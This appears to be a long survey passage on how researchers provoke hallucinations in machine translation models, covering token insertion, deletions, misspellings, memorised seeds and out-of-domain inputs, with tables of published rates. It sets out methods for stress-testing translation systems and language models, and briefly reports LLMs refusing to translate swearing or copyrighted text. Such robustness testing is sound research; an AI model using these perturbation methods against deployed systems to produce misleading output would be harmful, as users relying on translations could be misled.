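The model's behaviour on unaltered text fits this result. In the Romanian–English dataset, the source sentences with at least one unknown token had the lowest translation ratings. One of them was about a journalist who founded a periodical called "Cugetul" in July 1996, and the model translated it as a sentence about Article 6 of a European directive. The unknown token was just an opening quotation mark, so ordinary typing can produce unknown tokens. Sentences that contain them may also be difficult in other ways, but the insertion experiment avoids this problem because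 it leaves the rest of the sentence unchanged.

An Estonian–English model was much more robust. Its BLEU score stayed above 50 on a scale of 100 wherever the unknown token was inserted, while the Romanian model's fell to about 30. The noisier Romanian training data may explain the difference, but so may the different source language.

These scores also don't give a hallucination rate. A score of 30 is far above any failure limit in the previous section, but it summarises 200 sentences. It could mean that every translation changed a good deal, or that about two thirds lost all resemblance to the originals while the rest barely changed. Applying the two-threshold test to each sentence would distinguish these cases.

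Tang and colleagues then trained the Romanian model further, with a penalty that encouraged it to base each output token on fewer source tokens. They expected this to limit a stray token's influence over the whole sentence. They had no reference translations, so they used Google Translate to turn the outputs back into Romanian and compared the results with the source. On the sentences with the worst original translations, the model scored 24.5 BLEU, against 10.7 for a model that had the same extra training without the penalty. The improvement is large, but it was measured on unaltered sentences, so it does not establish that the new model resists insertions.

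The strong effect of unknown tokens is consistent with the other studies' use of common words. Raunak and colleagues chose common words for their plausibility and did not compare them with rare or unknown tokens. They also had 30 chances to break each sentence, while Tang and colleagues tried only one common word. An overall score can also hide rare failures. If "e" had caused one translation in 200 to fall from 90 to 0, the average would have dropped by less than half a point.

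The result for unknown tokens also doesn't apply to the 100 rarest tokens in the 2018 list, because those tokens are in the vocabulary. The model has a separate vector for each one and has usually seen it in training, if only a few times, whereas all characters and fragments outside the vocabulary share one placeholder. No experiment described here shows whether rare tokens cause more hallucinations than common ones in a modern Transformer.

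Which token to insert depends on the purpose of the search. The unknown token is a good first attempt at learning whether a model can hallucinate at all, because it takes only one translation per position. Someone with the model's code can insert it directly, and anyone else can try unusual symbols or quotation marks that may be missing from the vocabulary. This approach won't work on models that break unfamiliar characters into bytes, since they never need an unknown token. Common words are better for finding failures that users might meet, even though most insertions will do nothing.

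## Deleting characters, misspelling words and changing capitals

Deleting a letter, unlike inserting a token, gives the model nothing extra to translate or ignore, and people often leave letters out when they type. *Rare but Severe Neural Machine Translation Errors Induced by Minimal Deletion* (Shi, Grissom and Trinh, 2022) measures how often a single missing character or word ruins a translation between English and Chinese. Other researchers have misspelled or capitalised several words at once, and have tried these edits on much larger models.

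### Trying every possible deletion

Shi and colleagues tried every deletion instead of a random sample:

1. Translate 2,000 test sentences and keep those that score above 0.5 in BLEU.
2. Delete one character from a kept sentence and translate the result. Repeat for every character in the sentence.
3. Keep the translations that score below 0.1.
4. Read these by hand and sort them by type of error.

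Testing every single-character deletion in a sentence of n characters takes n + 1 translations, including one of the original. "Maternal breastfeeding." has 23 characters, including the space and the full stop, so it takes 24. The searcher can skip duplicates. For example, deleting either "e" in "feeding" gives the same string.

The models were standard six-layer Transformers trained on United Nations documents. Unlike most translation models, they process text one character at a time, so a missing letter removes one input symbol and leaves the rest unchanged. The error rates may therefore not apply to models that split words into pieces.

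The English versions of the Chinese outputs below show the four types of error.

| Altered source | Output | Type |
|---|---|---|
| Occupational heath and occupational risks | occupational ethics and occupational dangers | one word wrong |
| Christian PeaceAction Groups. | "Christian Peaction Groups", left in English | not translated |
| esidential institutions: services for children. | services for children | parts missing |
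| aternal breastfeeding. | raising funds for UN peacekeeping operations | unrelated |

The last output is a detached hallucination caused by one missing "M". It reads like a heading from a UN budget document, so the model may have reproduced a phrase from its training data.

For the model trained on a million pairs, 351 English sentences passed the first step, and deleting each character in turn gave 14,722 altered sentences. Of the resulting translations, 96 scored below 0.1. In 78 of these, the model only got a word wrong. The other 18 were severe errors, and 3 of those were unrelated to the source, about one for every 4,900 deletions.

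The score was a poor filter because word overlap is least reliable on short sentences, and these sentences averaged about 42 characters, or seven words. The "heath" output, for example, lost matches because it had one wrong word and used a different but correct Chinese word for "and". Without sorting by hand, Shi and colleagues would have reported 32 times as many hallucinations as they found.

### Deleting words, and adding training data

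Shi and colleagues repeated the search with whole words, in both translation directions, and with ten million training pairs. In the table, "BLEU" is the average score before and after the deletions, and the last three columns show the number of severe errors.

| Direction and training pairs | Deleted | Altered sentences | BLEU | Not translated | Parts missing | Unrelated |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
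| English–Chinese, 1M | character | 14,722 | 0.77 → 0.66 | 10 | 5 | 3 |
| English–Chinese, 10M | character | 30,079 | 0.80 → 0.64 | 33 | 0 | 0 |
| Chinese–English, 1M | character | 11,093 | 0.73 → 0.62 | 0 | 5 | 1 |
| Chinese–English, 10M | character | 14,031 | 0.78 → 0.67 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| English–Chinese, 1M | word | 2,521 | 0.77 → 0.48 | 3 | 0 | 5 |
| English–Chinese, 10M | word | 4,945 | 0.80 → 0.54 | 7 | 0 | 2 |
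| Chinese–English, 1M | word | 6,666 | 0.74 → 0.54 | 0 | 2 | 6 |
| Chinese–English, 10M | word | 8,461 | 0.78 → 0.58 | 0 | 1 | 9 |

Across all rows, character deletion produced 4 unrelated translations from 69,925 attempts, while word deletion produced 22 from 22,593. Deleting a word was about 17 times as likely to cause a detached hallucination. Trying every word also takes fewer attempts, because a sentence has fewer words than characters. However, losing one word out of seven can change the sentence's meaning, so the original reference may no longer be a fair standard. Anyone who deletes words should compare the output with the altered sentence before calling it a hallucination.

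Shi and colleagues note that word deletion lowered average BLEU much more than character deletion did, without drastically increasing severe errors. They take this as evidence that severe errors are a separate phenomenon from ordinary mistakes. The overall rate of severe errors supports them, since it only about doubled per attempt. But that rate includes untranslated and incomplete outputs, and unrelated outputs became much more common.

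The effect of more training data is less clear. The rate of severe errors was lower with ten million pairs in all four comparisons, but for English–Chinese character deletion it only fell from 0.12 to 0.11 per cent. Unrelated outputs fell from 4 to 0 with character deletion and stayed at 11 with word deletion, although the models trained on ten million pairs were also tested on more altered sentences. These counts are too small to establish the effect of more data, especially if several failures came from the same sentence.

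Untranslated output clearly became more common with more training data. The English–Chinese model left 33 altered sentences untranslated after training on ten million pairs, compared with 10 after training on one million. Shi and colleagues suspected that the model had learned to copy English from names left untranslated on the Chinese side of the training data. They removed every pair with English letters on the Chinese side from the one-million-pair set and retrained the model on the remaining 831,941 pairs. The retrained model left no sentences untranslated, but two of its outputs were still hallucinations, unrelated to the source.

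Deletions lowered average scores at least as much for English sentences as for Chinese ones, and deleting words lowered the English scores considerably more. Shi and colleagues had also expected Chinese to suffer more, because each Chinese character carries more meaning than an English letter. For the smaller models, the English scores probably fell so much because the English sentences had about seven words each and the Chinese ones about eleven, so each deletion removed a larger share of an English sentence.

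### Misspelling and capitalising several words

An exhaustive search becomes expensive with long sentences, and it only covers one deletion at a time. Xu and colleagues instead made one randomly misspelled copy and one randomly capitalised copy of each of their 50,000 English seeds, alongside the insertion test described earlier. They had two rules:

- To misspell words, delete characters with a probability of 0.1.
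- To change capitals, give words a capital first letter with a probability of 0.1.

The first rule could mean deleting one letter in ten or deleting a letter from one word in ten. The second reading better fits the printed example, which begins "Repulicans Abroad ar not runing a simila election". The full example has 25 words, five of which are missing one letter each. Misspelling one word in ten would have affected two or three words, while deleting one letter in ten would have removed about 13 of the 132 letters.

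The model had translated the original text well. After the misspellings, it produced a Chinese notice about administrators' right to keep or delete comments. The notice looks like standard website text and has nothing to do with Republicans or elections.

Misspelling made about one seed in 80 fail (623 cases) and capitalising about one in 185 (270), compared with one in 38 for insertion (1,307). Insertion caused the most failures even though it changed only one token, while the other two edits usually changed several words. Capitalising caused the fewest, probably because the model's training data contained many capitalised words in headlines and at the start of sentences.

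Xu and colleagues built the collection to pair each hallucination with a good translation of nearly the same sentence, so they could compare what happened inside the model in the two cases. They also separated repetitive hallucinations from relatively fluent ones. For the comparison, they cut the outputs to 15 tokens and used source sentences of length 30, so none of their cases comes from a two-word heading like the one about breastfeeding.

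When a sentence has several changes, a searcher cannot tell which one caused the failure. One solution is to undo them one at a time, which takes five more translations for the Republicans example. If correcting one word restores the translation, that misspelling was necessary for the failure. It may not have been enough on its own, so the searcher should also test a copy in which only that word is misspelled.

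Xu and colleagues report a failure that nobody deliberately provoked, on a German sentence written entirely in capitals. The sentence was about everyone's right to choose their profession and place of training, but their German–English model's translation began "THE PRIVACY OF ANY OTHER CLAIM" and included the invented word "EXTRAINING". Putting an input in capitals is a plausible thing to try, because text in full capitals may split into unfamiliar pieces. One example doesn't prove that the capitals caused the failure, but translating the same sentence in ordinary lower case would be an easy check.

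### The same edits on larger multilingual models

Guerreiro and colleagues (2023) used different and milder misspellings than Xu and colleagues, although they describe their edits as the same. They changed characters with a probability of 0.01, and their printed examples mostly contain wrong letters, such as "humams" and "eatly", rather than missing ones. At that rate, a sentence of 132 letters would get 1.3 errors on average, and about a quarter of such sentences would get none. They made sure that every capitalised copy had at least one changed word, but don't mention doing the same for misspellings.

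They took English sentences from FLORES, a set of 2,009 sentences from Wikipedia with translations into 101 languages, and tested 31 target languages. The table gives the average hallucination rate over all three kinds of edit. The numbers in brackets are counts of hallucinations, reconstructed by assuming 402 seeds per language (a fifth of the set), each edited in three ways. These counts reproduce all the published rates.

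| Model | 7 low-resource languages | 19 mid-resource languages | 5 high-resource languages |
|---|---|---|---|
| SMaLL100 | 0.213% (18) | 0.009% (2) | 0.017% (1) |
| M2M-100 small | 0.261% (22) | 0.140% (32) | 0% |
| M2M-100 medium | 0.083% (7) | 0.035% (8) | 0% |
| M2M-100 large | 0.296% (25) | 0.017% (4) | 0% |
| ChatGPT, March 2023 | 0.059% (5) | 0.183% (42) | 0% |

Newer systems have replaced all five models, but these rates are still useful for planning a search because they give an idea of how many failures to expect from a large multilingual model. Each model translated about 37,000 edited sentences, and none produced more than 54 hallucinations.

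The largest M2M-100 model hallucinated more than the medium one in low-resource languages, with 25 cases against 7. Its median across the seven languages was 0.08 per cent, or a single case, so three languages must account for at least 21 of the 25. One of them is probably Asturian, a language of northern Spain, where the largest model and SMaLL100 both hallucinated much more often than the smallest M2M-100 model. Results for one language can therefore misrepresent a model's general robustness. SMaLL100 had fewer cases overall than the largest model. Guerreiro and colleagues suggest that it benefited from training on equal amounts of text for every language pair.

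Most of these rates are lower than those for unaltered text in the first section. The smallest M2M-100 model, for instance, hallucinated on 0.254 per cent of unaltered sentences in mid-resource directions but 0.140 per cent of the edited ones. The two experiments used different detectors and partly different languages, and the edited sentences all came from the best-translated fifth. Even so, lightly editing well-translated sentences at random was not a quick way to collect hallucinations.

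Guerreiro and colleagues also asked whether better-translated seeds were safer. The correlation between a seed's original score and whether it led to a hallucination was very weak, from −0.02 to −0.05 across the four dedicated translation models. They conclude that the two are unrelated, but a correlation with such a rare event can hardly be large. For a yes-or-no outcome, it equals:

r = (difference in average score ÷ standard deviation) × √(p(1 − p))

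Here p is the share of edited sentences that led to hallucinations, and the difference is between the seeds that led to hallucinations and those that did not. For the smallest M2M-100 model, p is about 54/37,000, so the square root is about 0.038. Even if the seeds that led to hallucinations had scored one standard deviation lower than the rest, the correlation would be only −0.04. The reported value for this model is −0.05, so those seeds may have had noticeably lower scores. Part of that gap could come from differences between languages, since models translate worse and hallucinate more in low-resource ones. The result is therefore not a good reason to ignore translation quality when choosing seeds.

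In the journal version of the study, Guerreiro and colleagues hired annotators to check 223 flagged translations in ten languages. The annotators confirmed 194 of them, or 87 per cent, as hallucinations. Another 19 had other errors, and 10 were correct. The 87 per cent rate is far higher than the 3 in 96 from the character-deletion search, probably because Wikipedia sentences are longer than UN headings and the failure limit was lower.

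The journal version also added a more realistic source of errors. A speech-recognition program transcribed recordings of the same sentences, and the models translated the uncorrected transcripts. Guerreiro and colleagues discarded about 3 per cent of the transcripts because they had too many errors to count as small changes.

### How language models fail

ChatGPT's failures had little in common with those of the dedicated models. One sentence, edited by inserting "it", began "it Luxembourg has a long history". ChatGPT replied in Vietnamese that it could not translate the sentence into Vietnamese because it was in English. Its Czech reply to a misspelled sentence about a diverted plane followed the same pattern as the Lithuanian reply about sharks described earlier, and both ended with a word for "target".

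ChatGPT corrected the spelling in these two cases, so the misspellings were evidently not the obstacle. It seems to have continued the prompt instead of following it, since the prompt also contained an instruction, the source sentence and the word "Target:". The dedicated models often got stuck repeating characters, which ChatGPT never did in this experiment.

Smaller language models failed much more often. Farinhas, de Souza and Martins (2023), in *An Empirical Study of Translation Hypothesis Ensembling with Large Language Models*, tested the same kinds of edit on LLaMA and Alpaca, which have 7 billion parameters each. LLaMA is a general language model from Meta, and Alpaca is a version of it trained further on 52,000 examples of following instructions.

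They compared greedy decoding with two methods that sample many translations of a sentence and choose one. Ranking keeps the translation that a quality estimation program scores highest. Consensus, which they call minimum Bayes risk decoding, keeps the one most similar to all the others. The table also gives the share of unaltered sentences that each model translated into the wrong language. All figures are percentages.

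| Model and method | Wrong language, Czech | Wrong language, Ukrainian | Hallucinations after edits, Czech | Hallucinations after edits, Ukrainian |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA, greedy | 21.5 | 31.6 | 10.2 | 21.2 |
| LLaMA, ranking | 3.6 | 11.3 | 2.3 | 5.2 |
| LLaMA, consensus | 8.8 | 12.1 | 6.9 | 7.4 |
| Alpaca, greedy | 4.5 | 13.6 | 2.3 | 5.8 |
| Alpaca, ranking | 3.1 | 17.1 | 0.8 | 4.1 |
| Alpaca, consensus | 2.6 | 10.7 | 1.2 | 2.2 |

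With greedy decoding, LLaMA hallucinated on about one in ten qualifying sentences into Czech and one in five into Ukrainian. The instruction training and the two selection methods all reduced these rates. However, many of the failures may be wrong-language answers rather than detached hallucinations. LLaMA often answered in English even when the source was unaltered, and an English output shares almost no words with a Ukrainian reference. The hallucination rates mostly rise and fall with the wrong-language rates, although ranking with Alpaca is an exception in Ukrainian. Farinhas and colleagues did not separate the two kinds of failure, but a searcher can do so by running a language-identification program on every flagged output.

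GPT-4, a stronger model, did much better within months. Guerreiro and colleagues also tested it, using news and other sentences published after the stated end of its training data, and it produced no hallucinations in any language pair. ChatGPT failed more often than the dedicated models in some pairs, often by declining to translate. Current leading models are several generations newer than GPT-4, so they probably also withstand a few typing errors in well-supported languages.

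*Lius* (2026) describes an instruction-trained model that translates into Kupang Malay, a language of eastern Indonesia. In one test, the source contained "emudian", the Indonesian word "kemudian" ("then") without its first letter, and the model still produced the right expression. When the researchers deleted whole words, the model sometimes added unrelated ones, such as "bini" ("wife"). These are individual examples without error rates, but they agree with the English–Chinese finding that deleting a word does more harm than deleting a letter.

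In the least-supported languages, models can hallucinate even when the input is undamaged. *Is MT Ready for the Next Crisis or Pandemic?* (2026) examined language models translating into English from Dinka, spoken in South Sudan, and Kanuri, spoken around Lake Chad. Hallucinations were common in both, and the models often hallucinated throughout an entire set of medical conversations. Some outputs were random, some were on the right topic but unrelated to the sentence, and others added invented content to a real translation. Many outputs had religious themes, and some contained racist or violent text.

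Extra training can make hallucinations much rarer. *Mitigating Hallucinated Translations in Large Language Models with Hallucination-focused Preference Optimization* (2025) trained language models to prefer good translations to hallucinated ones. This cut hallucination rates by 96 per cent on average, and by 89 per cent in three languages left out of the extra training. The training examples came from translations of ordinary text, so the result does not show how well these models handle misspellings.

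Current language models also fail in ways unrelated to noise. Vasileva and Sim looked at low-scoring translations from English into Chinese, Russian and Japanese, and found that most of the bad cases were refusals or explanations. Models declined to translate swearing, threats or copyrighted text. One model, asked to translate "1/3" into Japanese, replied that no translation was needed and then gave a version in Japanese characters. Other outputs put a phrase like "Sure! Here is a possible translation in Italian:" before a normal translation. A word-overlap test would probably flag the refusals as hallucinations and miss the opening phrases, so a search on a language model should count refusals, wrong-language output, extra text and detached translations separately.

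*Evaluating Robustness of Large Language Models Against Multilingual Typographical Errors* (2025) sets up such a test more carefully. It adds typing errors at fixed levels to FLORES sentences and translates them into and out of English. Some prompts include worked examples that also contain typing errors but have correct answers. The same examples appear in every run. The prompts mark where the source sentence begins and ends, which may help the model distinguish it from the instruction.

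Random sampling also makes it hard to tell whether an edit caused a failure, because a language model's failure often disappears on a second attempt. If a model fails on 1 per cent of attempts at any sentence, edited or not, a search over 1,000 edited sentences will find about ten failures that the edits didn't cause. To rule out chance, a searcher needs to translate both the seed and the edited sentence many times and check that the edited one fails more often.

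## Choosing which sentences to perturb

Most of the searches described so far picked seeds at random and varied the edit, but the choice of seed can matter far more. On the same 50,000 English sentences, Xu and colleagues found nearly five times as many hallucinations by inserting a token as by capitalising words. Raunak and colleagues compared seeds by inserting the same common words at the start of 100 random training sentences and the 100 that their models had memorised most strongly. One of the random sentences produced a hallucination, compared with 51 of the most strongly memorised ones.

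### Measuring memorization

In this experiment, a model has memorised a sentence if it translates the sentence well only because it saw it in training. The memorization value puts a number on this:

memorization value = expected score with the sentence in training − expected score without it

The score is the overlap between the model's translation and the reference in the training data, measured in chrF or BLEU, for example. "Expected" means the average over many models, each with a different random sample of training data. Raunak and colleagues estimated the values for a whole dataset at once:

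1. Draw ten random subsets of the 160,000 German–English pairs, with about 101,000 pairs in each.
2. Train one model on each subset.
3. Translate every sentence with all ten models and score the results.
4. For each sentence, average the scores of the models that trained on it, and subtract the average score of the models that did not.

Each subset holds about 63 per cent of the pairs, so a typical sentence is in six subsets and missing from four. The analysis excluded any sentence missing from fewer than two subsets.

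Here are invented chrF scores, on a scale from 0 to 1, for one sentence:

| Models | Scores | Average |
|---|---|---|
| Six that trained on the sentence | 0.95, 0.90, 1.00, 0.85, 0.90, 0.80 | 0.90 |
| Four that did not | 0.30, 0.20, 0.25, 0.25 | 0.25 |

The memorization value is 0.90 − 0.25 = 0.65. The 100 most memorized sentences in the experiment had values of roughly 0.6 and above, so this one would probably be among them. But the estimate is unreliable because the second average comes from only four models. If one of them had scored 0.65 instead of 0.25, the value would be 0.55 and the sentence would fall outside the top 100.

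Sentences that the models translate badly can also have low values. Averages of 0.90 and 0.88 give a value of 0.02, and so do averages of 0.10 and 0.08. One pair in the dataset matches "und wir hatten keine ahnung, wo er war" ("and we had no idea where he was") with an English sentence about a technological problem. Its value is only 0.08, presumably because the models never learned the false pairing. A mispaired sentence like this is useless as a seed, since a correct translation of it would fail the seed limit.

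### Memorised sentences against random ones

Raunak and colleagues compared the 100 sentences with the highest memorization values to 100 random sentences from the rest. They ran the 30-word search described earlier on both sets, and repeated the comparison using different scores to compute the memorization value. One was exact match, which is 1 if the translation is identical to the reference and 0 otherwise.

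| Score in the memorization value | Random sentences that failed | Memorised sentences that failed | Failed insertions, random | Failed insertions, memorised |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| chrF | 1 | 51 | 1 | 431 |
| BLEU | 2 | 42 | 2 | 180 |
| Exact match | 4 | 8 | 5 | 30 |

Each set allowed at most 3,000 insertions. With chrF, about one insertion in seven caused a hallucination in the memorised sentences, compared with one in 3,000 in the random ones. On average, each of the 51 sentences failed with eight or nine of the 30 words, so someone starting from similar sentences could try a handful of words on each and still find many of the failures.

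The exact-match result is much weaker, and the difference between 8 and 4 could easily be chance. Exact match gives a translation with one wrong word the same score as complete nonsense, so it cannot identify sentences that a model has almost memorised. For this reason, chrF is a better choice for repeating the procedure.

Two more comparisons, with memorization values based on BLEU, support the main result. When the seeds came only from sentences above a memorization threshold, raising the threshold increased the number of failures. When the comparison used only sentences missing from at least four subsets, which makes the estimates more accurate, the random set had no failures.

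The memorised sentences are a strange collection. The last row of this table gives an ordinary sentence for comparison.

| Value | English in the training data | German |
|---|---|---|
| 0.94 | gobble, gobble, gobble, gobble. | mjam, mjam, mjam, mjam. |
| 0.82 | they insisted that i was lying. | frau: sie bestanden darauf, ich würde lügen. |
| 0.69 | move. no. move. no. | beweg dich! nein! (three times) |
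| 0.25 | so, recolonization is really very slow. | also, die wiederbesiedlung ist wirklich sehr langsam. |

In the second row, the English drops the speaker label "frau" ("woman"), and in the third it drops one of the repetitions. A model could hardly predict these omissions from other sentences, so it has to learn each pair individually.

Sentences like these are also prone to the false alarms that word overlap gives on short text. If the model translated "und mjam, mjam, mjam, mjam" as "and yum, yum, yum, yum", the test would flag a fair translation. Raunak and colleagues counted failures automatically, so a few of the 431 may be false alarms of this kind.

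### Does memorization cause the failures?

The experiment grew out of Vitaly Feldman's long-tail theory of 2020, which explains why a good model would memorise anything. A dataset can contain many rare kinds of example, the "long tail", with very few examples of each. A model that memorises one example of a rare kind will do better on the few similar ones it is later given, so memorisation is part of what makes a model accurate.

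Raunak and colleagues therefore hypothesised that memorised sentences are the most likely to produce hallucinations when perturbed. A plausible reason is that the model has learned the output for one particular input rather than how to translate it, so it has little else to rely on when an extra word makes the input unfamiliar. Memorised sentences also produce unusual attention patterns, much like those of hallucinations.

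The results fit this hypothesis but do not prove it. The dataset was tiny compared with those used for commercial systems. Raunak and colleagues expect the same effect in larger datasets, because rare words and sentences never disappear as a dataset grows, but they didn't test this. All the seeds came from the training data, so the experiment did not test new sentences that merely look odd. The memorised sentences also seem to differ from the random ones in wording and punctuation, and those differences could make a sentence fragile whether or not the model has memorised it.

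A better test would perturb the same sentences for models that had trained on them and models that had not. Dankers, Titov and Hupkes (2023) came close to this in *Memorisation Cartography*. They estimated memorization values for a million sentence pairs in each of five language pairs, using 40 models per language pair. Values from the first 20 models had a correlation of 0.94 with values from the other 20. For English–Dutch, they inserted more than 300 tokens at four positions in 1,000 sentences, half of which came from the same dataset as the training pairs.

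In models that had trained on the measured pairs, hallucinations tended to come from sentences with high memorization values, but this was not the case in models trained on other data. This is evidence that memorization itself matters, not just odd wording.

Seed filtering could also explain this result. By definition, a model usually translates a high-value sentence badly if it hasn't trained on it. If the test discarded badly translated seeds, as the 2018 procedure does, it would have removed many high-value sentences before anyone perturbed them. They would then be rare among the second group's hallucinations even if they were just as fragile.

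Deleting memorised sentences from the training data is not an obvious remedy either. When Dankers and colleagues removed groups of examples and retrained, removing those with high memorisation values tended to do the most harm. Models trained without them translated worse and hallucinated more readily after an insertion, roughly as Feldman's theory would predict.

### Finding memorised sentences more cheaply

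Training ten models is practical with 160,000 sentence pairs but takes a great deal of compute with tens of millions. In *Memorization Inheritance in Sequence-Level Knowledge Distillation for Neural Machine Translation*, Dankers and Raunak (2025) nevertheless trained ten for English–German, each on a random half of 48 million pairs. For their other language pairs, they trained only one extra model, on 90 per cent of the data, and compared it with the original model on the remaining 10 per cent.

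The shortcut takes one extra training run instead of ten, but it gives values for only a tenth of the data, and Dankers and Raunak call it "rather coarse". It may still be good enough for choosing seeds, because a wrong choice only wastes a few queries. But values from one model may not suit another. Smaller models in the same study reproduced the sentences that the large model had memorised no more often than other sentences.

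If no retraining is possible, a searcher can use features of the text to estimate memorization. Dankers and colleagues found that memorization values were higher when the reference contained a rare word (a correlation of −0.46 with the frequency of its rarest token), when the source words split into many pieces (0.40), and when the source was long (0.26). They trained a small network on 28 such features, and its predictions had a correlation of about 0.7 with the measured values. The network trained on English–German worked nearly as well for the other target languages. A searcher could therefore rank the training pairs by these features and perturb the highest-ranked first. But very high values are rare, so a predictor that is accurate on average may still miss many of the most memorized sentences.

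Raunak and Menezes (2022), in *Finding Memo*, use a different definition that needs no retraining. They count a training sentence as extractively memorised if the model, using greedy decoding, produces the exact training translation from the first 75 per cent of the source or less. In their example, the training data translates "Why study in Peru? Spanish Courses" as "Warum in Peru studieren?" ("Why study in Peru?"), and the model produces this translation from the first four of the six words. Checking a 20-word sentence takes at most 15 translations.

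Applied to a large English–German model trained on 48.2 million pairs, the check identified 520 of 208,242 sampled sentences (0.25 per cent), mostly template-like text with poor translations. Sentences that appeared twice in the training data were identified nearly twice as often as those that appeared once.

Raunak and Menezes then replaced one word at a time with another that suited the context. The German output stayed the same in 52 per cent of cases when the new word came after the decisive beginning, in 17 per cent when it came within it, and in 8 per cent when it was the first word. For instance, "Why study in Peru? Summer Courses" still came out as "Warum in Peru studieren?". Ignoring part of the source is an error, but the output is not detached. The two-threshold test cannot catch this error if it compares the output with the model's first translation, because the two are identical.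 Someone looking for hallucinations in these sentences should change the beginning.

One result seems to contradict the 2021 experiment, in which insertions at the first position broke the translations of half the memorised sentences. When Raunak and Menezes put an exclamation mark in front of the 520 sentences, the translations of 339 changed, and the new ones were much better on average (84 on COMET-QE, up from 55). For example, the German translation of "Victor Emmanuel II of Italy" had left out "of Italy", and adding the exclamation mark restored it.

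Part of the difference comes from how they counted. They accepted a new translation only if it also began with an exclamation mark, which a detached translation would be less likely to do. Any hallucinations would probably be among the other 181 sentences, whose outputs either stayed the same or lost the mark. They also reported the result for the best of five symbols.

The two definitions probably also select different sentences. *Counterfactual Memorization in Neural Language Models* (2021) applies the with-and-without comparison to language models and finds that it identifies rare, specific information rather than common knowledge, while extraction tends to find templates. None of these studies ran the two-threshold test on extractively memorised sentences, so it would be wise to compare 100 of them with 100 random ones before building a search around them.

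One advantage of the extraction method for people with only black-box access is that the sentences can transfer between systems. In October 2022, Raunak and Menezes took sentences that their own model had memorised, changed the endings by hand and entered them into public translation services. Google Translate rendered "ladies and doctors" as "meine Damen und Herren" ("ladies and gentlemen"), and Bing made a similar mistake on another sentence. These two examples show only that transfer is possible, but someone testing an online service could look for memorised sentences in a public dataset that the service probably trained on.

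Developers often compress a translation model by training a small "student" model on the translations of a larger "teacher". Dankers and Raunak found that students had an extractive memorisation rate 57 per cent higher than models of the same size trained on the original data, and produced 31 per cent more oscillatory hallucinations on average. Of the students' extractively memorised examples, 59 per cent matched the teacher's translations and not the original ones, so a tester should search both sets of translations.

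### Choosing seeds by predicted difficulty

A searcher who has no training data can still look for sentences that are hard to translate. *Estimating Machine Translation Difficulty* (2025) defines a text's difficulty as the expected quality of its translation and compares ways of predicting it. It scores each method by the rank correlation between its predictions and human ratings of the translations, where 1 is perfect and 0 is no better than chance.

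| Predictor | Correlation |
|---|---|
| Perfect predictor limited to one score per text | 0.224 |
| Sentinel-src-24 | 0.182 |
| Text length | 0.121 |
| GPT-4o, given only the text | 0.077 |
| Word rarity | −0.040 |

Sentinel-src-24, a program trained on human ratings of earlier translations, reads only the source text and scores how hard it is to translate. Its correlation with human ratings is low but close to the best possible with one score per text, because which texts are hard depends on the system and target language. It also favours long texts, so its scores are more useful for comparing sentences of similar length.

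Difficulty is a questionable criterion for choosing seeds, however. *Generating Difficult-to-Translate Texts* (2025) distinguishes text that is hard in itself from adversarial examples, which make small changes to text that is otherwise easy to translate. A perturbation search needs adversarial examples, and a hard sentence will often fail the seed limit. Guerreiro and colleagues found a weak correlation between seed quality and hallucination, but this does not show whether the harder seeds above that limit are more fragile.

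The texts that Sentinel rates as easiest include single words and strings of short, simple sentences. "Beweg dich! Nein!" is one such string, so filtering with Sentinel might remove one of the most memorised seeds in the German data. Human testers favour different texts. The most common difficulties in *Last Translation Benchmark* (2026), a collection of examples that current models fail to translate correctly, include words with several meanings, metaphors and cultural knowledge. A model that mistranslates a metaphor can still translate the rest of the sentence, so these examples are more likely to produce ordinary errors than text detached from the source.

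Predicted difficulty is more useful for finding natural failures, where no seed limit applies. Searchers can also learn what is difficult during the search. In *Searching the Internet for Challenging Benchmarks at Scale*, Xu, Zouhar and colleagues (2025) divided web text into about 3,000 topics and used a program to choose which topic to sample next. At each step it either tried a new topic or took another text from the topic with the worst translations so far, up to 25 texts per topic. After 4,500 samples, 6 per cent of the total, it had found topics almost as hard as the hardest ten. The hardest topic it found was the difference between prisons and jails, which few people would have guessed.

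The same method could choose seeds for perturbation. A searcher would group sentences by length, origin or rarest word, and run more queries on the groups that had produced failures. Hallucinations are very rare, however. At one failure in 3,000 insertions, nearly every group would have no failures for a long time, so the program would have nothing to guide its choices. It could instead use the average drop in translation score, which can be measured from every query. But Shi and colleagues' deletion experiments suggest that severe errors don't simply follow the average drop, so the program might choose sentences whose translations get slightly worse after an edit but never become hallucinations.

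## Using inputs far from the training data

In July 2018, the technology site Motherboard reported that Google Translate turned the word "dog", typed 19 times, into a religious prophecy when set to translate from Maori to English. The output opened with "Doomsday Clock is three minutes at twelve" and went on to mention the end times and the return of Jesus. The Christian Post repeated the test and got the same response (*Google Translate tells user about end times*). *Google Translate is fucking up and sending out doomsday messages* (Navlakha, 2018) reported that 16 repetitions were enough to produce the opening, and that more made the message longer.

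This kind of search needs no seed sentence. A Google spokesman called the prophecy "a function of inputting nonsense into the system, to which nonsense is generated". Alexander Rush, who studied machine translation at Harvard, explained that training teaches a model to produce text that looks like human language, so a very strange input can produce fluent text unrelated to it.

The strangest outputs involved Somali, Hawaiian and Maori, which have little translated text. Sean Colbath, a translation researcher at BBN Technologies, suggested that the religious content appeared because Google might have trained on the Bible for such languages. Repeating "ag" as Somali produced phrases about cubits and the "sons of Gershon", which resemble verses in Exodus and Numbers. But Google declined to say whether its training data included religious texts, so this remains a conjecture. Training on the Bible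 also can't explain everything, since one output mentioned the Doomsday Clock, a modern symbol of nuclear danger.

The output disappeared from Google Translate after Motherboard sent Google an example. Anyone testing an online service should therefore save the exact input, language setting, output and date.

### Training on one kind of text and testing on another

Odd examples from a public service do not give a failure rate. Researchers can measure one by training a model on a single domain, meaning one type of text, and then testing it on others. Müller, Rios and Sennrich (2020), in *Domain Robustness in Neural Machine Translation*, did this for German–English:

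1. Train a standard Transformer on 1.1 million sentence pairs of medical text.
2. Translate 2,000 sentences from each of five domains: medicine, law, information technology, film subtitles and the Koran.
3. Draw 100 translations at random from each domain and judge them by hand.

In one example, the source was "Aber geh subtil dabei vor" ("But be subtle about it"). The translation began "Pharmacokinetic parameters are not significantly affected in patients with renal impairment", which would suit a medicine leaflet.

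The table gives BLEU scores out of 100 for this model and a second one trained on all five domains. The last column is the share of test words that are not in the medical training data.

| Test text | Trained on medicine | Trained on all five | Unknown words |
|---|---|---|---|
| Medicine | 61.5 | 61.4 | 2.4% |
| Law | 25.3 | 62.3 | 9.4% |
| Information technology | 17.1 | 44.7 | 20.1% |
| Subtitles | 3.4 | 18.5 | 18.2% |
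| Koran | 1.1 | 15.9 | 18.6% |

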